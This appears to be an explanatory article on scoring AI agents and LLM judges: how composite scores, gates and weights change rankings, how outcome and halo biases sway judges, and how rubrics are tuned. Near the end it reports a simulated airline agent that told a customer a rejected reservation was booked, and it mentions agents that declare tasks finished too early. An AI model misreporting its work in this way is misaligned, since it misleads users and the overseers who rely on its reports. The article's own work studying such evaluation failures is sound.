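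Another common method rescales each criterion so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result then depends on which agents are included. With a weight of 0.6 on outcome, A leads B by 0.72 to 0.70 on the original scores. After rescaling, A has 0 for outcome and 1 for reasoning, B has 1 for outcome and 0 for reasoning, and B leads by 0.60 to 0.40. Adding a weak third agent, with an outcome score of 0.20 and a reasoning score of 0.70, makes the range of outcome scores much wider. A's rescaled outcome score rises from 0 to 0.8, and A leads B by 0.88 to 0.60. Fixed scales avoid this problem, although an evaluator still has to decide what counts as a full point.

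The scale a judge uses can affect its scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared scales for rating the sentiment and toxicity of texts. On a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings from 47 percent of the judge designs differed from human ratings by at least a medium-sized effect, compared with 18 percent on a scale from 1 to 7 and 13 percent on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the difference between scales came from toxicity, where negative numbers may be confusing because toxicity has no natural opposite. A rubric that marks reasoning from −3 to 3 could have a similar problem, but the experiment didn't test that.

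### Averages lose which runs were sound

A composite score can hide whether an agent succeeds in the same runs where it reasons soundly, and changing the weights or scales won't reveal it. Suppose agents C and D each attempt ten runs and reason soundly in five. C succeeds in exactly those five runs, while D succeeds in exactly the other five. Both get the same composite score under any weights, because each has five soundly reasoned runs and five successes.

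| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, success | 5 | 0 |
| Sound reasoning, failure | 0 | 5 |
| Unsound reasoning, success | 0 | 5 |
| Unsound reasoning, failure | 5 | 0 |

Agents C and D both have an outcome score of 0.5 and a reasoning score of 0.5, so their composites are 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 under every weighting. But C succeeds on exactly the tasks where its reasoning is judged sound, while D succeeds on exactly the tasks where its reasoning is judged unsound. D may be getting its answers in a way that its written reasoning doesn't reflect, or the judge may be marking sound reasoning as unsound.

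A gate, which gives no credit unless the agent meets a required condition, separates C and D. If a run counts only when the agent both succeeds and reasons soundly, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0. The evaluator has to apply the gate to each run, because the average success and reasoning scores don't determine how often success and sound reasoning occur together. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs and reasons soundly in a share q, the share with both can range from p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. If the reasoning scores of A and B are also shares of runs, A could have both in 50 to 60 percent of runs and B in 40 to 70 percent, so either could come first under the gate.

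### Other ways to combine the scores

The table applies four rules to the four agents, with equal weights where the rule uses weights.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of the two scores | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gate on each run | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

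A gate suits requirements that strengths elsewhere should not offset, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Its main drawback is that wrongly failing the check reduces the whole run's score to zero. Suppose an agent succeeds and reasons soundly in every run, but the judge wrongly fails its reasoning 10 percent of the time. In a weighted average that gives reasoning 0.3, the agent scores 0.97. With a gate it scores 0.90, and with three independent gates with the same error rate it scores 0.73. If the judge makes this error more often with one agent's writing style than with another's, the gate also magnifies the resulting bias in their scores.

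Adding checks to a gate makes it harder to pass, even when every check is accurate. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each check passes all of them 66 percent of the time if there are four, and 21 percent of the time if there are fifteen. Scores from gated benchmarks with different numbers of checks are therefore not comparable.

Half of Asthana and colleagues' composite score comes from automatic checks, about 15 per task, and half from the expert rubric. Analytical rigor is one of the rubric's five criteria, so its nominal weight is only 10 percent. They calculated the composite with and without a gate that sets a report's whole score to zero if the expert gives a zero on any criterion.

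| Agent | Without gate | With gate | Reports with a zero (of 70) | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 | 12.9% |

The gate widened the gap between o3 and Claude from 11 points to 23. It barely lowered o3's score because o3's seven bad reports got zeros on all five criteria and had hardly any points to lose. Claude's 29 gated reports would otherwise have averaged about 28 points. The stricter rule in the last column also requires a rubric average of at least 2.5 out of 3 and a pass on at least 80 percent of the automatic checks. Under that rule, the three agents were statistically indistinguishable. Only one expert graded each report, with a second reviewing the grades, so a single harsh zero could erase a report's score.

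Medical schools have studied the same problem in exams. *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules* (Onishi et al., 2018) examined decisions about whether trainee doctors were ready to practice unsupervised. The reliability of the decision was 0.86 when high scores on some of the four components could make up for low scores on others, and 0.33 when trainees had to pass all four. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) analyzed an exam with three parts, each with a reliability above 0.75. The estimated agreement between the overall decision and that of an equivalent exam was only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is partly because only 7 of the 147 students failed, which makes it hard to identify the failures consistently. Agents on difficult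 benchmarks fail far more often, so the drop in reliability may be smaller for them.

Taking the lowest score as the composite prevents any compensation between criteria, and it ranks B above A. But it ignores improvements on every criterion except the weakest, and measurement noise lowers it. If an agent's true score is 0.70 on each of ten criteria and each measurement has an independent error of typically 0.10, the lowest of the ten will average about 0.55. Compensation may also return if the minimum is used at only one stage of scoring. In *AdaRubric* (2026), a system for scoring agents' trajectories, evaluators can take the lowest score across steps when any failed step should disqualify the agent. But the system takes this minimum separately for each quality and then computes a weighted sum, so good scores on other qualities can still offset a disastrous step on one.

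**The geometric mean.** This rule multiplies the scores, with the weights as powers:

S = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₖ^wₖ.

The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. With a geometric mean, losing a point lowers the composite more when the score is already low, and a score of zero makes the composite zero. *DialFork* (2026), a benchmark in which systems locate procedural errors in agents' conversations, uses a geometric mean partly for this reason. A system that flags every conversation catches all the faulty ones, but its composite score is heavily reduced because it also flags all the sound ones.

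Tofallis favors multiplying the criteria together because changing the unit of one criterion then multiplies every agent's score by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. He also notes that a weighted average can never rank some all-rounders first. Suppose one candidate scores 9 and 1 on two criteria, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4 on both. The third loses under every weighted average, but the geometric mean with equal weights ranks it first.

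However, the geometric mean still lets a high score offset a low one, and it makes little difference when scores are moderate. A leads B until the outcome weight reaches 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary average. The result also depends on whether the geometric mean is taken before or after averaging across runs. Taking it for each run and then averaging gives C a score of 0.5 and D a score of 0, as the gate does. Both agents get 0.5 if their scores are averaged first.

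**Counting criteria.** Another way to keep a large margin on one criterion from offsetting losses on others is to compare agents in pairs and count how many criteria favor each. This ignores the size of every difference, and the results can be circular. In an OECD handbook example with 60 indicators, country a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. With only two criteria, outcome and reasoning, two agents tie whenever each criterion favors a different one.

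Publishing the outcome score and the reasoning score side by side lets readers decide how to weigh one against the other. Paruolo and colleagues recommend not combining components that conflict strongly, and telling users how much influence each component really has. With separate scores, however, many pairs of agents, including A and B, will have no agreed order. An evaluator who needs a ranking can declare a range of acceptable weights and rank only the pairs whose order is the same across the whole range. When Pan and colleagues tried this on a set of human ratings called HUMAINE, they could rank an additional 2.5 percent of all pairs. Those extra rankings contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for pairs in which one response was at least as good on every criterion.

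Separate averages still don't distinguish C from D. To tell them apart, evaluators need to publish a joint table showing how many runs had sound or unsound reasoning and, within each group, how many succeeded or failed. Möltner and colleagues recommend something similar for exams because reducing such a table to a single index loses important information. The table requires a cutoff for sound reasoning, so it doesn't separate a barely adequate argument from an excellent one. It also requires enough runs to fill four cells. An agent that succeeds with sound reasoning in 20 percent of its runs has an 11 percent chance of never doing so in ten runs.

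The judge's errors also affect the table. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, always through sound reasoning, and the judge wrongly marks 10 percent of that reasoning as unsound, about six runs will look like lucky successes. An evaluator should have someone reread such runs before treating them as evidence about the agent.

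## How far published rankings depend on their weights

Several benchmark teams have recalculated their own rankings under other weights, and most of them report few changes.

### An online store with three scores

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven models run a simulated online clothing store for 30 to 45 days. Customers order around the clock, suppliers change their prices or fail, and the agent can carry out only a fixed number of operations in each half-day window. The composite score is

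0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity.

Business is the growth of the store's net assets, scaled so that an agent that attends but never acts scores 0 and the best of several simple scripted policies scores 1. Reliability averages on-time shipping and the handling of returns, and continuity is the share of windows that the agent attended. A program computes all three from the store's records. The composite mixes a financial result with conduct, but none of the three scores measures reasoning.

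| Model | Business | Reliability | Composite | Composite minus business | Composite with weights 0.5/0.4/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.086 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.095 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.109 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.122 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.112 | 0.608 |
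| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.140 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.161 | 0.471 |

Every model attended every window, so continuity adds 0.1 to each composite score and has an effective weight of zero. The other components raise weak models' scores the most. Muse's composite is 71 percent higher than its business score, while DeepSeek's is 14 percent higher, so the gap between them narrows from 0.388 to 0.313.

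The top four places and last place are the same under the published weights, the reliability-heavy weights in the last column, and a score based on business alone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap places when reliability counts for more. With continuity fixed at 0.1, they swap once the business weight falls below about 0.59. Even under the published weights, GPT-5.6 Sol passes the benchmark's thresholds more often than Gemini, in 19 percent of runs compared with 15 percent.

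This is the only one of the 21 possible pairs of models in which one model is better at business and the other is more reliable. In the other 20 pairs, the same model leads on both scores, so no set of positive weights could reverse the order.

The test covers only the models, so it leaves out a comparison that does depend on the weights. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also recruited people with e-commerce experience, who scored 0.708 on average, higher than any model. These experts scored slightly lower than DeepSeek on business (0.599 against 0.614) but made up for it with a reliability score of 0.944. With the weight on continuity kept at 0.1, DeepSeek would rank first if the weight on business were above about 0.77.

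The human score depends even more on which attempts count. Each human result is one selected attempt, and two of them came from coached retries. Using the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below Claude Opus 4.8's.

### Why other weights usually give the same order

Unlike *StoreBench*, *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, scores reasoning. It gives reasoning a weight of 0.3, code 0.3 and the final result 0.4. It also recalculates the ranking of 13 agents under all 66 combinations of weights in steps of 0.1. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau never fell below 0.846, so at most 6 of the 78 pairs of agents changed order. Ranking the agents on the final result alone reversed 5 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first under 60 of the weightings,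 and MiMo-V2-Pro came first under the six that put the most weight on code.

*FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of how agents use tools in financial tasks. A model judge supplies six of them, which together carry 67 percent of the nominal weight. Giving the judged and computed measures equal weight as groups, or removing any single measure, kept the same three agents on top and left the rank correlation with the original ranking (tau) at 0.974 or higher. Removing the pass rate did not change the order. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which grades investment banking work, the ranking was also fairly stable when criteria were worth 1 to 100 points instead of 1 to 10, and when one category of criteria counted triple.

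Rankings like these are stable mostly because the criteria rise and fall together across models. Suppose two criteria have the same spread and a correlation of ρ. One evaluator weights them 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80. The correlation between the two composites is then

(0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ).

If the criteria are unrelated, the correlation between the two composites is 0.47, and the choice of weights matters a great deal. If the correlation between the criteria (ρ) is −0.5, the composites are almost uncorrelated. The correlation between the composites rises to 0.79 when ρ is 0.5 and to 0.96 when ρ is 0.9. In *StoreBench*, business and reliability correlate at 0.90 across the seven models.

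Scores on different criteria rise and fall together, partly because of general ability and partly because a single failure can lower several scores at once. An agent that stops halfway through a task loses points for completeness, accuracy and anything else that depends on the missing half.

### Sessions that ended too early to measure

In Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues' *CogArena* (2026), the ranking depends more on the treatment of such failures than on the weights. Four inexpensive models took ten psychology experiments in a web browser, ten times each. Completing the experiment counts for 15 percent of the score, accuracy compared with people for 35 percent, and showing behavior typical of people, such as cooperating after the other player has cooperated, for 50 percent.

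The four models ranked in the same order under these weights and three alternatives, one of which gave no weight to completion or accuracy. But 124 of the 400 sessions had too little data to test even half of the typical behaviors (by weight), so Fernandez and colleagues report averages with and without these sessions.

| Model | All sessions | Measurable sessions only | Measurable sessions (of 100) |
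|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 |

Qwen moves from last place to third when only measurable sessions count, and to second if typical behavior is also the only criterion. The average in the first column shows what a researcher can expect after handing the model an experiment, and the average in the second shows how the model behaves if it gets far enough to be measured. The second average doesn't compare the models on the same experiments, because Qwen had no measurable sessions on three of the ten. It also leaves out a real weakness, since 191 of the 233 sessions that failed a completion check ended because the agent declared the task finished too early.

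A program that pressed random keys scored 31.3, higher than Qwen's average over all sessions. It finished every experiment, which earned it at least 15 points each time. This ranking does depend on the weights, because on typical behavior alone Qwen leads the random program by 22.8 to 18.4.

### Leaderboards that count the same ability twice

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found much less stability at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 models came first at least once. When the random weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed 12 percent of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on mathematics, within the top tenth.

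These components are whole benchmarks that test abilities as different as mathematics and following instructions, not criteria in one rubric. A leaderboard of thousands of models also probably has many close contenders for first place, so its leader is easier to displace than the leader among seven. The 38 percent therefore isn't an estimate of how often a rubric's leader would change. It does show that first place can be unstable even when overall correlation is high, since all 15 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated.

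Those correlations depend on which models are in the comparison. Across all 4,576 models, scores on mathematics and on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, correlated at about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 better-known models the correlation was −0.64. For two criteria with a correlation of ρ, Sha and Zhao prove that no composite with positive weights can correlate with both above

√((1 + ρ)/2),

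which is 0.42 for this group. A ranking that is stable across a wide range of models can therefore be sensitive to weights among the few that a buyer is actually considering.

Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and together had a third of the nominal weight. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places, although tau between the old and new rankings was still 0.946.

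A leaderboard can easily create this kind of overlap by accident, for example by listing a benchmark and a selection of its questions separately. If one of six equally weighted benchmarks appears four more times, its share of the composite rises from 17 to 50 percent. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tested the effect on 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations by adding four exact copies of one benchmark at a time. When every entry had equal weight, models moved by an average of 1.95 places. Lin and Lin then reduced the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that an isolated benchmark and its four copies would each get a fifth of the original weight. The average movement fell to 0.63 places, though one model still moved by 44 places.

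This correction can do worse than equal weighting when developers report only some of the scores. If a model has a score for the original and none for the copies, the benchmark gets only a fifth of its intended weight for that model. With a quarter of the copied scores present, the correction moved models 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 under equal weighting. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores for reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

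Related benchmarks with different questions are harder to weight. In Lin and Lin's simulations, new measurements of the same ability reduced measurement error, but copies did not. An evaluator may therefore want to keep related benchmarks but limit their combined weight. Even benchmarks with similar descriptions may measure different things.

*Dual Exam* (2026) normally gives every test item equal weight, so domains with more items count more toward the ranking. When its four domains are weighted equally instead, GPT 6 Astra stays first but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from sixth to second. The 200 items in the social domain come from only 40 templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 unrelated items would.

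### What a stable ranking leaves untested

A ranking can be stable under different weights even if its criteria measure nothing useful. If a judge's scores on every criterion reflect one general impression, every set of weights gives the same order, whether that impression comes from sound reasoning or fluent writing. The 0.846 in *DSAEval* could arise whether the reasoning scores measure something useful or mostly repeat the judge's view of the code and the result.

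*TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on earth-science data, checks stability and validity separately. For stability, it recalculates the ranking on its process score under other weights. For validity, it tests whether the components of that score predict correct answers, and finds that they do. This is better evidence than stability alone, although a capable model may follow the approved workflow and get the answer right without the workflow being the reason.

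A composite score's validity is especially doubtful when it rewards behavior that isn't clearly good. In 31 percent of testable cases in *CogArena*, models showed behaviors that good performance requires. In 66 percent, they showed human preferences and biases that it doesn't require. The score for typical behavior combines both kinds of behavior, so a high score is weak evidence of ability.

A similar question arises about the strategy games in Yuan, Zhang and colleagues' *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025). Twelve models played a tower defense game, a card battle and a turn-based duel, and could revise their strategy after each round. Yuan and colleagues report the win rate together with four other measures:

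- how often the model submits a new strategy after a failure, which they call over-correction risk;
- how often a revision fixes a rule violation or turns a loss into a win;
- how quickly the win rate improves over the rounds;
- how often the model exceeds its budget.

One paper credits o3-mini, an OpenAI model, with the highest "composite process score" but gives no formula for it. Its closest substitute is a radar chart that plots five measures on spokes, with a larger area meant to show better reasoning. But the area depends on the order of the spokes. If an agent has full marks on two measures and zero on the others, its area is positive when those two spokes are adjacent and zero otherwise.

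Much of this process score measures the outcome a second time. A model that exceeds the budget forfeits the match, which lowers both its win rate and its budget score, and the rate of exceeding the budget correlates with the win rate at −0.95. Successful revisions and improvement over the rounds also depend largely on winning. The improvement measure favors models that start weakly, since a model that wins three quarters of its first rounds has little room to improve.

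The over-correction measure is the most doubtful, because it penalizes any revision after a failure, even a good one, and gives full marks to an agent that never changes a losing plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised after 78 percent of its failures, and 62 percent of those revisions worked. Qwen-Max revised after 49 percent, and 17 percent of those revisions worked. Qwen-Max therefore scores better on this measure, although it won 30.5 percent of its matches and Claude won 52.5 percent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that Claude repaired about 48 percent of its failures, compared with 8 percent for Qwen-Max and 19 percent for o3-mini. Reweighting would not reveal this flaw, because o3-mini has the best or joint best score on at least four of the five measures and would stay near the top under almost any weights.

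## Controlled experiments on what sways a judge

To find out what a judge responds to, researchers change one thing in a record and compare the judge's verdicts on the two versions. Changing the weights on the judge's scores can't show this. The edit can be something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as how a gamble turned out, or something that should, such as the logic of one step.

### The same decision with a different result

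Outcome bias means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind a list of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death.

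Across all seven pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

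Another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, because students might suspect that a real physician knew more than the description revealed. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Even the result of the option he turned down affected the ratings. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice of the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

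*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version.

| Decision | Scale | Rating after good result | Rating after bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses surgery, 1988 | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses surgery, 1988 | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses surgery, 2023 | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
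| Patient chooses surgery, 2023 | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Man takes the $300 gamble, 1988 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

The differences in the replication were 1.10 standard deviations when the physician decided and 0.77 when the patient did. These are larger than in 1988, but the designs are too different for a direct comparison. Neither experiment included a version without a result, so it isn't clear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

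Most people in the replication thought the result should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and they still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Some of the overall effect may be a disagreement about what makes a decision good. An evaluator who wants raters to judge soundness has to define it for them, although the students in the 1988 study agreed with the definition and were still swayed by the outcome.

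The effect may also depend on the question asked. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, the main preregistered analysis did not confirm that chance results change people's judgments of how ethical a decision is.

### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Their experiments ruled out this reason for considering the result by telling raters everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

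A judge who reads an agent's whole trajectory sees nearly everything the agent saw. If the agent accepted a bet at known odds, the judge learns nothing more about its reasoning from the loss. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem proves that there is a mistake somewhere, so the judge is right to search harder for it. Lower reasoning scores on failed runs therefore don't prove outcome bias, and a clean test for it has to assign the result at random.

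### Lessons that agents draw from luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran such a test on 11 language models, but had them write advice instead of grades. Many agents keep written lessons from earlier runs and read them before later ones, so misreading one result can affect decisions long afterward.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed that one tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of its last few hundred runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. The model read a scripted run in which an agent picked one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the run either a success or a temporary error with no information about its cause. The model then wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

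One more failure barely changes the evidence in such a log. For example, the success rate of a tool with 211 successes in 240 runs falls from 87.9 to 87.6 percent. Yet when the better tool had failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. That rate was only 0.4 percent when models were told about the failure but given an irrelevant note, and 0.2 percent when they were given the same lesson after a reported success. Neither the news of the failure nor the lesson had much effect on its own.

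Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool the models chose. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4 percent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 percent of the time with the irrelevant note.

Some switches after a failure were not clear errors, because the tool could plausibly still have been broken. This was the case in half of the tasks, where the effect was about 18 percentage points. In the other half, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and the effect was about 4 points.

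Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39 percent of cases after reading the lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One of Claude's lessons included the line "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the overall rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model write that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1 percent. Neither change affected Mistral Large 4 much. The study covers one lesson read once, and the models named a tool but didn't run it, so it doesn't show how such errors build up in an agent's memory.

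Model judges may also overlook bad logic because the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this bias as "fallacy oversight". Telling a judge to disregard what it has seen may not help much. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges an earlier score for the work they were grading. On the one numerical task where it tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced that score's influence. Knowing the outcome may influence a judge in the same way, which is a reason to withhold it rather than ask the judge to ignore it.

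### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes this effect in language-model judges. The effect could explain why their scores on different criteria overlap, but so could real differences in quality.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, separates the two explanations statistically. Judges' scores for different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. After the audit removed the part of each score that a statistical model could predict, the average correlation fell to 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Real differences between essays therefore accounted for much of the original correlation, but not all of it.

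The audit could not establish whether people are any better, because the results for the same human raters depended on how the statistical model was fitted. Their leftover correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when it was fitted to people alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to people and language models together. The audit therefore reports its planned comparison as uninterpretable.

A common precaution is to have the judge consider one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs. When Peng and colleagues asked judges about four or five rubric items at once on a coding agent's trajectory, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. The loss on coding could come from a halo effect or from the difficulty of searching a long record for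 several things at once. Asking about each item separately can't completely remove a halo effect, because the judge still sees the polished final answer each time.

### Planting known flaws

A judge should also lower its score when the reasoning gets worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this with records from research agents, which search for sources and write reports. A language model rewrote one step of a trajectory or one passage of a report to introduce a specific flaw, such as a claim that the evidence didn't support, and left the rest unchanged. Two people with graduate training checked that the flaw was present only in the edited version. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 140 pairs with flawed reasoning, 132 with flawed tool use and 200 with flawed reports.

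Fourteen models scored the two versions separately. A judgment counted as correct only if the model gave the original a strictly higher score. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments for five of the models.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
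| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

The best scores were 45.7 percent for reasoning, 54.5 percent for tool use and 47.5 percent for reports, and no judge was best at all three. REFLECT counts ties as errors, so a low figure shows that a judge is insensitive to flaws, not that it prefers them. A judge that noticed 45 percent of the flaws and gave ties on the rest would get 45 percent without ever preferring a flawed version. A judge that assigned scores at random, with no ties, would get about 50 percent. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, which is practically impossible for random scores and suggests that it nearly always gave ties.

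Judges did much better when they assessed individual steps or passages instead of whole records. GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.1 to 55.7 percent on reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1 to 55.4 percent. Judging the whole record worked better for flaws that are visible only in context, such as a report that drifts off topic. All of these judges are older than the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models in Nakayashiki's experiment, so newer judges may do better.

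### Why narrow questions get better answers

Peng and colleagues asked models whether a research report or coding trajectory met one specific rubric item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which caught only a third of the flawed reports in REFLECT, was the most accurate on research reports, at 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on coding trajectories, at 89.4 percent. Both figures average the accuracy on items that the work met and items that it didn't, so guessing would get 50 percent. Human annotators scored 94.5 percent on reports and 90.5 percent on trajectories against the final labels, so the best models were roughly as accurate as people.

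Peng and colleagues specified what the judge should look for in each item, and they removed the roughly 6 percent of items that were ambiguous or impossible to check. In REFLECT, the judge had to notice a flaw that nobody had mentioned and lower a general score because of it. Judges are evidently much better at checking a stated requirement than at finding an unexpected mistake. A detailed rubric can use this ability, but only for mistakes its writers anticipated.

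When judges got an item wrong, they often accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement or added conditions that weren't in the rubric. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding trajectories, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Telling judges to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so evaluators can't assume a prompt that improves one judge will improve another.

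Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority answer removed most of its random inconsistency but not its consistent mistakes. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with the same error rates would overlap by only about 4 and 7 percent, so these judges shared more mistakes than chance would predict.

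Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. The more a judge's mistakes resembled those of another model, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.51. This was not an experiment, but it means a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

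Judges are most consistent when they are given the right answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) converted exams into rubrics with official answers and found that cheap and expensive judges gave nearly identical scores, with the choice of judge accounting for 0.2 percent of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer, so the result is good evidence that models can compare an answer with a key, but little evidence about whether they can assess reasoning. *Curse of Knowledge* also warns that judges with a reference answer tend to penalize valid solutions that differ from it.

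### Tuning a rubric against true results

An agent's narration alone can change a judge's verdict on identical actions. Often the judge over-credits the agent, marking failed work as successful. In one simulated airline conversation, the booking system rejected a reservation because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A judge with a generic rubric passed the run with high confidence.

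Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce such errors by rewording the rubric without changing the judge model. The judge first uses a generic rubric to score some runs with known results. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, together with their true results, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The method keeps the version whose scores agree best with the true results on a separate set of runs. The judge then applies this rubric to new runs without seeing their results.

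The final rubric for customer-service tasks had five criteria, including whether the agent had fulfilled the request and obtained the customer's explicit confirmation. Quinn and colleagues tested it on 62 new runs, 52 of which had failed.

| | Generic rubric | Tuned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs marked as successes (of 52) | 9 | 6 |
| Successful runs marked as failures (of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 72.6% | 77.4% |

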